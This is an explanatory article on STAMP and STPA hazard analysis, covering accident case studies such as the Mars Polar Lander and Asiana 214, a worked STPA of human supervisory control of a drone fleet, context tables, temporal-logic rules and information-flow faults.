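# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis (STPA) of information flows in distributed autonomous and AI-enabled systems

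## How STAMP and STPA explain accidents

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, ideally before they build it. It is based on an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced STAMP in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and developed it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). STAMP treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over what a system does. Control can be inadequate because a part breaks, two pilots misunderstand each other, or a program's requirements have a gap. Aviation, defence and the car industry use STPA widely, as Leveson reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), while the process industries mostly keep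 to an older technique.

### Accidents in which no part fails

STPA is a reaction against older methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, the analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects forward. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with the accident and works back through combinations of events, joined by AND and OR, to the failures that could produce it. Both methods divide the system into parts, study them separately and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for people who apply STPA, explain that this works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as in the whole, there are no feedback loops, and it is enough to examine interactions in pairs. Finding a machine's weight by weighing its parts meets these conditions, but judging the safety of a computer-controlled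 machine often does not.

The best-known case for STAMP and STPA is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999. Its engines were supposed to slow the descent and shut off when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. But when the legs unfolded, still high above the ground, the vibration made the sensors send a false touchdown signal. The software requirements did not mention this noise, perhaps because nobody expected the program to be running yet. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The program registered a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the vibration was within the design specification, the sensors sent the signal that the design required, and the computer responded as specified.

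This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent back no data during its descent. In his *Testimony*, Thomas Young, chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, called the false signal the most probable cause. The special review board of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) also found other explanations plausible, including a loss of control, according to the *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that SpaceNews published.

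JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists the early shutdown among the potential "failure modes", so such a case can be described as a failure after the event, but it is harder to find beforehand. An analyst running an FMEA on a leg sensor asks what happens if the sensor breaks or sticks, and this sensor did neither. An analyst could have included a false touchdown signal in a fault tree, but only after thinking of one, and looking for broken parts does little to help with that.

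Probabilities do not help much either. Analysts often assign each failure a probability and combine the numbers into a figure for the whole system. That figure is meaningful only if failures occur at random with a known frequency, as they roughly do when metal corrodes or a relay wears out. Software does what its programmers wrote, and Leveson traces most software-related losses to wrong or incomplete requirements. Many fault trees include a box labeled "Software Fails", which she criticized in her 2004 paper as useless and misleading. Adding spare copies, the usual remedy for unreliable parts, can make matters worse. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem came from the code that managed the redundancy.

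Some older methods also look beyond failures. HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), the common technique in chemical plants, searches for deviations from intended operation, such as "no flow" in a pipe. Leveson calls it very powerful, but on the lander the intended behaviour was itself the flaw. She reports very few scientific comparisons that could show how much more STPA finds in practice.

### Safety as a control problem

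Reliability is the probability that a part will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve, but the same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. Systems theory, from which STAMP takes its name, calls safety an emergent property because it arises from the way the parts interact. STAMP's basic unit is therefore the safety constraint, a condition that the system or a component must satisfy to prevent a hazard.

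Leveson illustrates this with a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that, on any fault in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A signal indicated low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls with the water flow still low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. The design lacked a constraint that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow to the reactor, and more reliable valves and computers would not have supplied it. For the software, this constraint becomes a requirement to open the water valve before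 the catalyst valve.

In STAMP, each constraint must be enforced by a controller, which is a person, program, learned model or organisation that issues control actions. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly to include interlocks, backup equipment, operating procedures, regulation, insurance and the incentives inside a company.

Analysts draw the controllers in a hierarchical control structure, placing those with more authority higher on the page. In civil aviation, air traffic control sits above the flight crew, the crew above the aircraft's automation, and the automation above physical systems such as engines and brakes. Downward arrows show control actions, meaning commands or decisions, and upward arrows show feedback. The automation both controls the brakes and is controlled by the crew. Leveson's general diagram continues upward through company management and regulators to the legislature,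 with one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it. Controllers on the same level, such as two drones in a fleet, may also exchange information without either having authority over the other.

An arrow in the diagram means only that the design provides a way to send the information. The message may never arrive, it may be false, and the recipient may disobey it, sometimes for good reason. Deciding who controls whom can also take some thought. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but the pilot has no authority over the airspace, so the declaration counts as feedback. Leveson and Thomas reserve "control" for decisions made in pursuit of a goal, usually with some supervision of whoever carries them out. They add that mislabelling an arrow seldom affects the results much, because the later steps examine missing feedback as well as missing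 commands. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe action, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component with no way to detect the conflict.

### The basic loop

A control structure is a hierarchy of loops that all have the same form. The controller issues a control action, the action changes the process, and feedback about the process returns to the controller. The controller uses the feedback to update its process model, which is what it takes to be true about the process, its surroundings and other controllers. It then chooses its next action using that model and its decision rules. In a person, the process model is a mental model. In a program, it may be a few variables, and saying that the program "believes" the aircraft has landed means only that a variable records that it has.

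Leveson takes the requirements for such a loop from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to determine the system's state. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while a model for air traffic control needs many. Every such model must include the system's current state, the ways that state can change, and the relationships among variables that the controller must maintain. A person who supervises an automated controller also needs a model of how the automation behaves.

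Thomas uses this loop to explain the Mars Polar Lander accident. The process was the descending craft, whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The computer received feedback indicating touchdown while the craft was still in the air. Its process model then had the craft on the ground, so it issued a command to disable the thrusters, which would have been correct if the craft had landed. The description would also fit if a short-circuited sensor had sent the same signal. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas regard the older view that accidents are chains of failures as a subset of STAMP.

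One drawback of this wider scope is that the analysis gives a manager no single number to compare with a target. Leveson defines risk in STAMP by how effectively the controls enforce the safety constraints, whereas older methods use the probability and severity of failures.

### The four steps of STPA

STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. STPA turns them into a procedure with four steps:

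1. Decide what the analysis should help to prevent.
2. Draw the system's control structure.
3. Look for control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how the harm could come about.

In the first step, the analyst lists losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as injury, a failed mission or disclosure of private data. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. STPA separates hazards from losses because designers rarely control everything that lies between them. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind direction and may not be able to choose the distance to the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. "Brake failure" is not a hazard because it names a component and one possible cause,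 and listing it this early narrows the search for other causes.

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, the constraint is that they must maintain it. A further constraint is that if they do violate it, the system must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies a particular device, so designers can still choose how to meet it.

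Once the control structure exists, the analyst checks each control action in it for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action that, given or withheld in a particular context, leads to a hazard in a worst-case environment. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an airliner's automatic brakes.

| How the control action is unsafe | Example |
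|---|---|
| Not provided | The armed autobrake does not brake during the landing roll |
| Provided | The autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff |
| Wrong timing or order | The autobrake brakes too late after touchdown |
| Wrong duration | The autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

The "provided" category also includes commands with the wrong content, such as too little braking, or uneven braking that turns the aircraft. Duration applies only to continuous commands. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but an analyst can still miss contexts in which a command would be unsafe. Whether a brake command is safe, for example, depends on whether the aircraft is landing or taking off.

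The context must also be the actual state of the system, not what the controller believes. An entry such as "the autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" includes a cause, which belongs in the fourth step. The analyst also can't remove an entry because a backup exists. The pilots might well notice the braking and disable the system in time, but STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst can't assume they will.

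A loss scenario describes how an unsafe control action comes about, or how a safe one is not carried out. The Mars Polar Lander is an example of the first kind. Thomas (2020) illustrates the second in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* with the 2008 crash of a Learjet 60 in South Carolina. The pilots rejected the takeoff and commanded reverse thrust to slow the aircraft. An exploding tyre had damaged the sensors on the landing gear, so the computer's process model wrongly showed the aircraft in flight. The computer ignored the command and increased thrust instead. Although the sensors were damaged, Thomas notes that the control system operated exactly as its designers intended. Engineers use such scenarios to derive requirements, design changes, operating procedures and test cases, each traceable to the loss it is meant to prevent.

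A companion method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), applies STAMP to accidents that have already happened. Analysts have used it to study the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. A protection system there closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, as designed, but this also trapped the gas that was raising the pressure in the reactor.

### Beliefs and the information behind them

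A controller chooses its actions using a process model, its representation of the process it controls. That model comes from the controller's initial training or programming and from information supplied by sensors, displays and other controllers. If the model is false, a competent controller can issue a command that is reasonable given the model but leads directly to a hazard. Anyone who examines only the quality of the decision will find little wrong with it.

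An accurate signal can also lead to a false belief. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and the control panel indicated that it had moved when it had not. The designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, which it had. Leveson connects such accidents with operators' distance from the machinery. Operators who stood beside their machines could feel them vibrate and hear them change pitch, but operators in a control room have only the information the designers thought to send them. Designers who did not foresee a situation are unlikely to have foreseen what operators would need to know in it.

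Leveson concludes that software that only gives advice still exerts indirect control, because it shapes the beliefs of the person who sends commands to the equipment. This counters developers' common argument that a decision aid is not safety-critical because it sends no commands itself.

When a system has several controllers, one may hold a false belief about another. Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching to land with its autothrottle in HOLD, a mode in which it would not add power by itself. The autothrottle would leave this mode if the crew disconnected the autopilot and switched off both pilots' flight directors, the displays that give steering guidance. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and asked for the flight directors to be switched off. The other pilot replied "okay", but one flight director stayed on, and nothing in front of the pilot flying showed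 this. When the aircraft sank below its glide path, the pilot flying raised the nose, expecting the autothrottle to add thrust. The thrust stayed at idle, and the aircraft struck a sea wall. In Thomas's analysis, which he warns simplifies a complicated accident, the unsafe control action was raising the nose at that airspeed. He attributes the pilot's belief that the autothrottle would add thrust to the spoken "okay" and the absence of any indication to the contrary.

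## A worked analysis of an operator, a fleet controller and drones

A person supervising a fleet of drones also depends on another controller's reports. Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, cite early studies in which one operator could control only four or five vehicles but supervise about twelve. They applied STPA to a general model of such a fleet. Software called the fleet controller works out a plan (a "course of action"), a human operator approves or denies it, and the drones carry it out. Because the model is general, designers can use the results before choosing aircraft or screens.

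### Losses, hazards and control structure

The study lists three losses: a failed mission, death or permanent disabling injury, and lost or damaged drones or equipment. It traces several hazards to them, including these:

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| H-1: The drones do not complete the mission's objectives and tasks | Failed mission; death or injury |
| H-2: A drone loses its structural integrity | Lost or damaged equipment |
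| H-3: The drones break their minimum or maximum separation | All three |

A fleet that flies perfectly but arrives too late is unsafe in STPA's terms, because a failed mission counts as a loss. The entry for structural integrity looks too narrow, since a drone that breaks up above a crowd could injure people as well as destroy equipment.

The operator, at the top of the control structure, tells the fleet controller the mission's purpose and later approves or denies each plan. The fleet controller sends tasks to the drones, and a flight controller on each drone commands its propulsion and mission equipment. The drones report their health and status back up the structure. The operator and the fleet controller each have their own process model of the drones, the environment and the mission, so their assessments of whether a plan is still good can differ.

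The proposed plan also travels upward and counts as feedback, so the search for unsafe control actions (UCAs) does not cover whether the fleet controller proposes plans too often. An analyst can find that problem only in the fourth step, when looking for the causes of a bad approval.

### Unsafe ways to approve a plan

Johnson and colleagues check the "approve" command against the four UCA types:

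| Type | UCA |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The operator does not approve a plan that fulfils the flight or mission objectives |
| Provided | The operator approves a plan that does not fulfil them |
| Wrong timing or order | The operator approves a plan too late, when it will no longer fulfil them |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because an approval is a single command with no duration |

Each of the three UCAs traces to all three hazards. Even withholding an approval could bring two drones too close together if the plan awaiting approval would have separated them. The analyst then repeats this analysis for "deny" and every other control action in the diagram.

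Leveson and Thomas recommend writing each UCA in five parts, which for the late approval are:

- **Controller:** the operator
- **Type:** provides too late
- **Control action:** "approve"
- **Context:** when the plan no longer fulfils the flight or mission objectives
- **Hazards:** H-1, H-2, H-3

The order of the parts can vary, but the context must be included. A common mistake is to give the outcome instead of the context, as in "the operator approves a plan, resulting in a collision", which leaves a designer with no condition to detect or prevent.

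Inverting a UCA gives a constraint on the controller. Here, the operator must not approve a plan that no longer fulfills the objectives. This is nearly useless as an instruction, since an operator who knew that the plan was out of date would not approve it. The designers need to find out why the operator might be unaware that the plan is out of date.

### Why an approval comes too late

The study gives three groups of reasons. First, a plan may become urgent after it reaches the operator, and nothing in the design alerts the operator to the change. Second, a plan may go out of date between approval and execution because the operator approved it far in advance, interference delayed the command to the drones, or nothing in the system detects changes that invalidate an approved plan. Third, the fleet controller may update the plan so often that the operator cannot finish assessing one version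 before the next arrives.

The study gives no timings for this last scenario, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose the fleet controller issues a new plan every 20 seconds and the operator needs 25 seconds to review one. The operator starts reviewing the first plan as soon as it appears and approves it at 25 seconds, but the second plan replaced it at 20 seconds. The operator then reviews the second plan and approves it at 50 seconds, ten seconds after the third plan replaced it. Every approval comes too late, because each plan is replaced after 20 seconds and is at least 25 seconds old when its review ends. This happens even though nothing has failed. The software updates the plan as its designers intended, the radio link delivers every message, and the operator reads carefully.

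An operator who drops each review when a new plan arrives never approves anything, so the drones go without a plan that would have served the mission. An operator who skims to keep up may approve a bad plan. The same update rate can therefore lead to all three UCAs in the table. Johnson and colleagues list this scenario under late approval but note that a scenario can also trace to other UCAs.

This scenario matters because the fleet controller may have replaced the plan for a serious reason, such as another aircraft entering the area. The reason could also be minor, such as saving a little battery power, and the old plan might still have worked. If the operator's message contains only the word "approve", the fleet controller could apply the approval to the newest plan, which the operator has not read.

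Johnson and colleagues derived this scenario from a model and do not report testing it on operators. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* describes degraded communication, unclear roles and misaligned intent between operators and autonomous agents in a multi-drone certification programme run by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. These problems are broader than endless review, so they support the scenario only in a general way.

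### A constraint and the hazard it creates

One recommendation in the study directly addresses endless review. It requires that the system not enter a state in which the operator cannot give input because the plan keeps changing, but leaves the designers to choose how to prevent this.

The designers could make the fleet controller hold each plan for longer than review and transmission take. If a message takes two seconds in each direction (again an illustrative figure) and review takes 25 seconds, the fleet controller must hold each plan for more than 29 seconds. The 25 seconds must be the longest review the design allows, because if it were an average, the slower reviews would still end too late.

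Alternatively, the designers could number the plans and make the fleet controller reject any approval of an old version. This would prevent the drones from flying an outdated plan. But with updates every 20 seconds and no hold, the fleet controller would reject every approval and the drones would never receive a new plan, which can also lead to a failed mission.

Holding a plan can also be dangerous. Suppose the fleet controller holds each plan for 30 seconds, and five seconds into the hold a drone detects an aircraft on the planned route. The fleet controller can work out a better plan, but the constraint makes it keep showing the operator the old one for another 25 seconds. In that time the operator may approve a plan that the fleet controller already has the data to reject. Under the original design, the operator would have received a corrected plan sooner.

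This is why Johnson and colleagues say that analysts must repeat STPA after each design change. A second pass might add a constraint that the fleet controller must withdraw a held plan when new data show it is unsafe, alert the operator, and reject any approval of that plan. But in fast-changing conditions, frequent withdrawals would bring back the endless review. The drones would then need something safe to do without an approved plan, such as circling in separate areas. Circling uses battery power and time, so the analyst has to examine it too.

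The study's full analysis produced 130 loss scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers, such as which controller must check that a command is still appropriate between approval and execution, and when an operator may approve a plan in advance. A small control structure can yield this much material, but the number of scenarios does not indicate how many would occur in a real fleet.

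Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) use the same example to introduce STPA in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*. They then turn to combinations of actions by several controllers, for which they think STPA needs more guidance.

### Context tables

So far, finding the right context has depended on the analyst's insight. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, called this approach ad hoc and gave UCAs a formal structure. He writes each one as (SC, T, CA, Co), where SC is the source controller, T the type, CA the control action and Co the context. A combination is a UCA only if it can cause one of the system's hazards.

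T has only two values, "provided" and "not provided". Thomas moves timing into the context because an engineer cannot tell from words like "too early" what to build. In one of his examples, a space station's robotic arm captures a vehicle "too early", which he restates as capturing it while the vehicle's thrusters are on.

In this form, the late approval becomes "the operator approves a plan after it has stopped fulfilling the objectives". Logically, this is one case of approving a plan that does not fulfil them. Thomas still keeps separate columns for early and late actions in his tables, because he found that analysts identify more hazardous actions and more causes when they have to consider timing explicitly. The drone example supports him, since an analyst who started only from "the operator approves a bad plan" might look for faults in the planning software and never ask how long a review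 takes.

Thomas divides the context into variables, each with a set of possible values. A context table lists every combination of values, and the analyst decides for each combination whether giving or withholding the command would be hazardous. The illustrative table below is for the "approve" command and uses two variables: whether the plan fulfils the objectives, and whether the drones need a new plan now because they cannot safely continue with the old one.

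| Plan fulfils the objectives | Drones need a new plan now | Hazardous to approve? | Hazardous to approve late? | Hazardous not to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The published UCA for a missing approval covers any plan that fulfils the objectives. The table narrows it to cases in which the drones also need the plan. Thomas points out that a controller's process model must contain at least the variables in its hazardous contexts, so the operator needs feedback on whether the plan fulfils the objectives and whether the drones need it. In the scenario where a plan becomes urgent without any alert, the operator lacks the second kind of feedback.

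If neither variable changes, an operator in the situation described by the last row has no safe choice. Approving sends the drones off on a bad plan, and not approving leaves them without one. Thomas gives a formal test for such conflicts. He defines three functions:

- HP is true if providing the command in a given context causes a hazard.
- HNP is true if not providing it causes a hazard.
- R is true if the controller is required to provide it.

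Safe behaviour must satisfy two rules in every context:

- HP → ¬R (if providing the command is hazardous, the controller must not provide it)
- HNP → R (if withholding the command is hazardous, the controller must provide it)

Where HP and HNP are both true, no value of R satisfies both rules. Software can find these conflicts, but people usually have to resolve them by changing the design. Thomas gives the example of a train moving during an emergency, when opening the doors and keeping them shut are both dangerous. He suggests letting passengers escape into neighbouring cars while the train brakes. Giving the drones a safe way to wait would serve a similar purpose, because they would then rarely need a new plan immediately.

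Sometimes designers have to accept the lesser of two hazards. In an example from a nuclear plant, closing a steam valve contains a leak of radioactive coolant but also removes cooling from the reactor. Thomas assumed that it may be best to keep the valve open if the other cooling systems are inadequate, and asked that experts review the assumption.

Two variables with two values each give four contexts, and therefore eight candidate UCAs, because the command can be provided or not provided in each context. Ten such variables would give 2,048 candidates for a single command. Thomas calls the manual procedure a brute-force approach and offers ways to reduce the work, such as starting with broad variables and splitting them later. For instance, "the plan fulfils the objectives" could be split into separate variables for the drones' positions, their battery levels, the weather and other air traffic.

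Software can also generate all the candidates, so the engineers only have to delete those that are not hazardous. Thomas says they do not need to add any, which is true only if the list of variables is complete. If the analyst had left out the drones' need for a new plan, the conflict in the last row would not have appeared. Thomas acknowledges that the method still relies on people to find the relevant variables.

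### From a UCA to a temporal-logic rule

Once a UCA has this structure, software can translate it into linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about how a system behaves from one step to the next. A rule of this sort can constrain software but not a human operator, so the example here is a related UCA for the fleet controller: it sends the drones tasks from a plan after a newer plan has replaced it. The corresponding rule is:

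G(replaced → ¬send)

In the formula, G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore means that at every step, if a newer plan has replaced this one, the fleet controller does not send tasks from it. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) uses this pattern for any command that is hazardous when provided.

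The choice of variable limits what the rule can establish. The fleet controller can compare version numbers to tell whether a newer plan exists, but this doesn't show whether a plan still serves the mission. That depends on conditions in the world. Even the newest plan may already be out of date, so software that obeys the rule could still send the drones on a bad plan.

Timing is harder to translate. For a command that must not come too late, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner propose the rule G((context → command) ∧ ¬(context U command)), where ∧ means "and" and U means "until". Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, show that this rule rejects correct behaviour. If the command comes as soon as the context arises, the second half of the rule is false. If the command does not come at once, the first half is false. The rule can therefore hold only if the context never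 arises. They replace it with a rule that the command must come at the first step in which the context holds:

(context → command) ∧ G(¬context → X(context → command))

X means "at the next step". The first part covers a context that already holds when the system starts.

This rule works for a controller that can act immediately, but it would work poorly for the drone operator, who would have to approve a good plan as soon as it appeared, without reading it. The rule counts steps and does not measure elapsed time. To allow for a review, the analyst would have to define the context differently, for example as the moment when the review period ends.

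"Not provided" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the controller must give the command at every step while the context lasts, or at least once before the context ends. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the second meaning, which suits the drones because the fleet controller needs to send them a new plan only once.

Translating requirements into formulas by hand also makes simple mistakes more likely. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner illustrate their method with a train door that must not close on a person. Their written requirement concerns an open door with someone in the doorway, but their formula describes a door that is already closed. A program that satisfied this formula could still close an open door on a passenger.

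### Behaviour models and tests

Engineers can check a model of the software against the rules before anyone writes the final program. In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's method, they draw the controller as a statechart, a diagram of its possible states and the conditions for moving between them. A tool converts the statechart into input for a model checker, a program that searches the model's possible behaviours for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of steps as a counterexample, and the engineers correct the statechart and run the check again. For the fleet controller, a counterexample might be a sequence in which plan 8 arrives just after plan 7 is approved, and the software still sends out plan 7.

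Petzold and von Hanxleden generate the statechart from the rules instead. Their tool starts with one state for each control action and one for sending nothing, then adds transitions to satisfy each rule. For the rule above, it would add a transition that takes the fleet controller out of the "send" state when a newer plan exists. They prove that the resulting statechart obeys every rule used to build it, except those against acting too early, because obeying those would require information about the next step's context in advance.

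The method also assumes that the UCAs do not conflict, so engineers would first have to resolve cases like the last row of the context table. Safety rules alone do not guarantee a useful controller, since a fleet controller that never sent any plan would satisfy G(replaced → ¬send). Petzold and von Hanxleden therefore have the analyst also list desired control actions, which state when a command should or should not be given to achieve the system's goals. They demonstrated the method on a car's adaptive cruise control. The generated model had the same four basic states as one other researchers had built by hand, but developers still had to add initial values and calculations, such as how the car's speed changes.

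Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then generate test cases from the checked model. Their tool searches for paths through the model and selects tests that cover its states, transitions and the safety requirements from STPA. It also records which requirement each test covers, so engineers can trace a failed test back to a UCA and its hazard. They tried the method on cruise-control software for a small Lego robot. This trial shows that the steps fit together but gives little evidence of how well they would work on a large system.

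For the fleet controller, one test would issue plan 7, replace it with plan 8, and then deliver an approval of plan 7. The software passes if it sends the drones nothing from plan 7. Another would deliver the approval and the new plan at the same step, to check which one the software handles first. A third could confirm that the software holds each plan for 30 seconds, but it could not show that 30 seconds is long enough for the operator. Finding that out requires timing people as they review plans. Johnson and colleagues warn against relying on simulation alone in early design, because it reveals only what its designers set out to test. Simulation is well suited, however, to measuring how long a review takes once the analysis has shown that review time matters.

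## How faulty information leads to unsafe control

The drone operator who approves an outdated plan falsely believes it is current, because a newer plan arrived during the review. Information can also produce false beliefs when it is missing, wrong, misread or sent to the wrong recipient, or when two sources contradict each other. An information flow is hazardous if any of these faults, including delay, leads to a hazard. Analysts look for these faults in the fourth step of STPA, when they identify loss scenarios.

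### Faults on the way to the controller

The table below applies six faults to the airliner's automatic brakes. The cases adapt and extend examples from Leveson and Thomas.

| Fault | What happens | What the autobrake's process model then shows | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sent | The design has no signal to show whether the brakes obeyed a command | The brakes are already on | Does not brake |
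| Lost | The touchdown signal does not reach the computer | The aircraft is in flight | Does not brake |
| Late | Filtering delays the wheel-speed signal | The aircraft is in flight, for some time after it has landed | Brakes too late |
| Wrong | A sensor reports a touchdown during takeoff | The aircraft is landing | Brakes during takeoff |
| Correct but misread | Wheel speed briefly reads zero while the anti-skid system is working | The aircraft has stopped | Stops braking too early |
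| In conflict | Sensors disagree in a crosswind landing, and the software trusts the wrong one | The aircraft is in flight | Does not brake |

A message sent to the wrong recipient causes two of these faults at once. If a drone receives the position report meant for another, it has wrong information and the intended recipient has none.

Several rows end in the same false belief but need different remedies. Leveson and Thomas therefore tell analysts not to stop at "flawed process model" or "touchdown signal not received". The signal may be missing because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and not spinning fast enough, or because a wheel-speed sensor has broken. A spare sensor would help if the first one had broken, but on a wet runway it would report the same low speed. Leveson and Thomas also warn against listing single causes, such as "sensor failure", outside a scenario. Such a list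 hides how causes combine and turns the analysis back into an FMEA.

Information missing from a design is hard to notice because nothing visibly breaks where the gap is. Pilots using a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking its pedals, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals would have hidden the problem, so the handbook recommends adding the missing movement.

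Software may also use a default value when information is missing. TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision, starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground. Pilots can restart it in the air, where those values may be false. Its process model would then be wrong from the start, and it could fail to give a needed warning.

Better sensors do not help when the controller misinterprets a correct signal. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the device correctly detected movement, treated it as theft and disabled them. The cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. The device needed another piece of information to distinguish theft from transport by ferry.

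People handle conflicting information in ways that are harder to predict. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, provides templates that help analysts without human factors training write scenarios about this. In one, a person keeps their first explanation of events because the signal that contradicts it does not stand out. In another, the sources agree only because they depend on the same data, so one error makes all of them wrong. For example, a drone operator might check a map against a status list and feel reassured when they match. If both use the position that the drone reports, they can match even when that position is wrong.

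### Safe commands that go wrong

A controller with a correct process model can still be part of an accident. Loss scenarios therefore include safe commands that are not carried out, as on the Learjet, as well as UCAs. Harrington divides these two types into four classes, which she takes from Thomas. Her example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which audits manufacturers of medical devices. In each class, a manufacturer's devices are performing below standard:

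1. The reports to the FDA show the problem, but the FDA does not order an audit.
2. The reports do not show the problem, and the FDA does not order an audit.
3. The FDA orders an audit, but the audit does not take place.
4. The FDA audits the manufacturer, but the manufacturer keeps making unsafe devices.

Better reports would help only where the existing reports hide the problem. An agency with the right information may still lack the authority to act on it. In another of Harrington's examples, a hospital manager knows that a ward is understaffed but cannot hire nurses.

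Commands are also information and can have the same faults as feedback. Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and firing a dummy missile. The weapons software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed, and apparently nobody involved knew this. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software turned the pilot's safe command into an unsafe one by firing a live missile instead.

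A command can also take effect too late. On a military aircraft, a maintenance worker engaged a mechanical lock to stop the bomb bay door from closing while he was in its path. People in the cockpit then commanded the door to close, but the lock held it open. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the old command took effect and the door killed him. Designers could prevent this by making such commands expire after a few seconds.

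Some accidents combine both types of scenario. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft, therefore did not deploy. The pilots assumed that they had deployed as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. The pilots' first command was reasonable, but the aircraft did not carry it out. Because they believed it had, they gave a second command that was unsafe. An analyst who looked only at the switches would not ask how the pilots could have known that the reversers were still closed.

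Software may also issue a command and immediately update its process model as if the command had worked. Engineers can check a program for this flaw, but Leveson and Thomas note that it is harder to rule out in people, who may update their mental models without being aware of it.

### Intent and authority as information

So far, the faulty information has concerned the state of a physical process, but a person who delegates a task also has to convey what they want and how much the other party may decide. McDermott and Folds (2024), in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, propose using STPA to analyse this information as it passes between people and machines. They presented the idea at a September 2024 workshop sponsored by the US Army and the Systems Engineering Research Center. The presentation sets out a model and an example but no experiment,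 and it gives no data for its claim that misinterpreted information will cause most accidents and mission failures.

The model is called RECITAL, which stands for Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent, and Transfer of Authority Language. Rules of engagement limit what a controller may do. Commander's intent describes what the person in charge wants to achieve. A transfer of authority changes who has control. The language is meant to express all three in a form that machines can read and people can understand.

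Intent consists of an expanded purpose, key tasks, an end state, and "expressives", which convey things such as urgency. McDermott and Folds illustrate this with a chief executive who wants to hire someone to run the company's data work within two months. He asks his human resources director for three candidates within 30 days and reserves the final choice for himself. The director and a colleague pass the search to an outside firm, along with a draft job description and a list of selection criteria. If the firm received only those two documents, it would know whom to look for but not the deadline or the reason for the hire, so it could find excellent candidates but deliver them too late.

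According to McDermott and Folds, a transfer of authority may require communication about four things, and each is difficult for its own reason:

| Information | Why it is hard to pass on |
|---|---|
| Intent | The person in charge states it directly, but in broad and subjective terms |
| Rules | They are usually stored somewhere else |
| Operational plans | They need adjusting almost in real time |
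| Capabilities and limitations | They are built into design or training and are generally not accessible |

Suppose a drone with a worn battery passes from one crew to another. The first crew has learned to keep the drone's flights short, but the handover message, though accurate, gives only its position and current task. The second crew believes the drone has its full range and sends it on a route it cannot complete.

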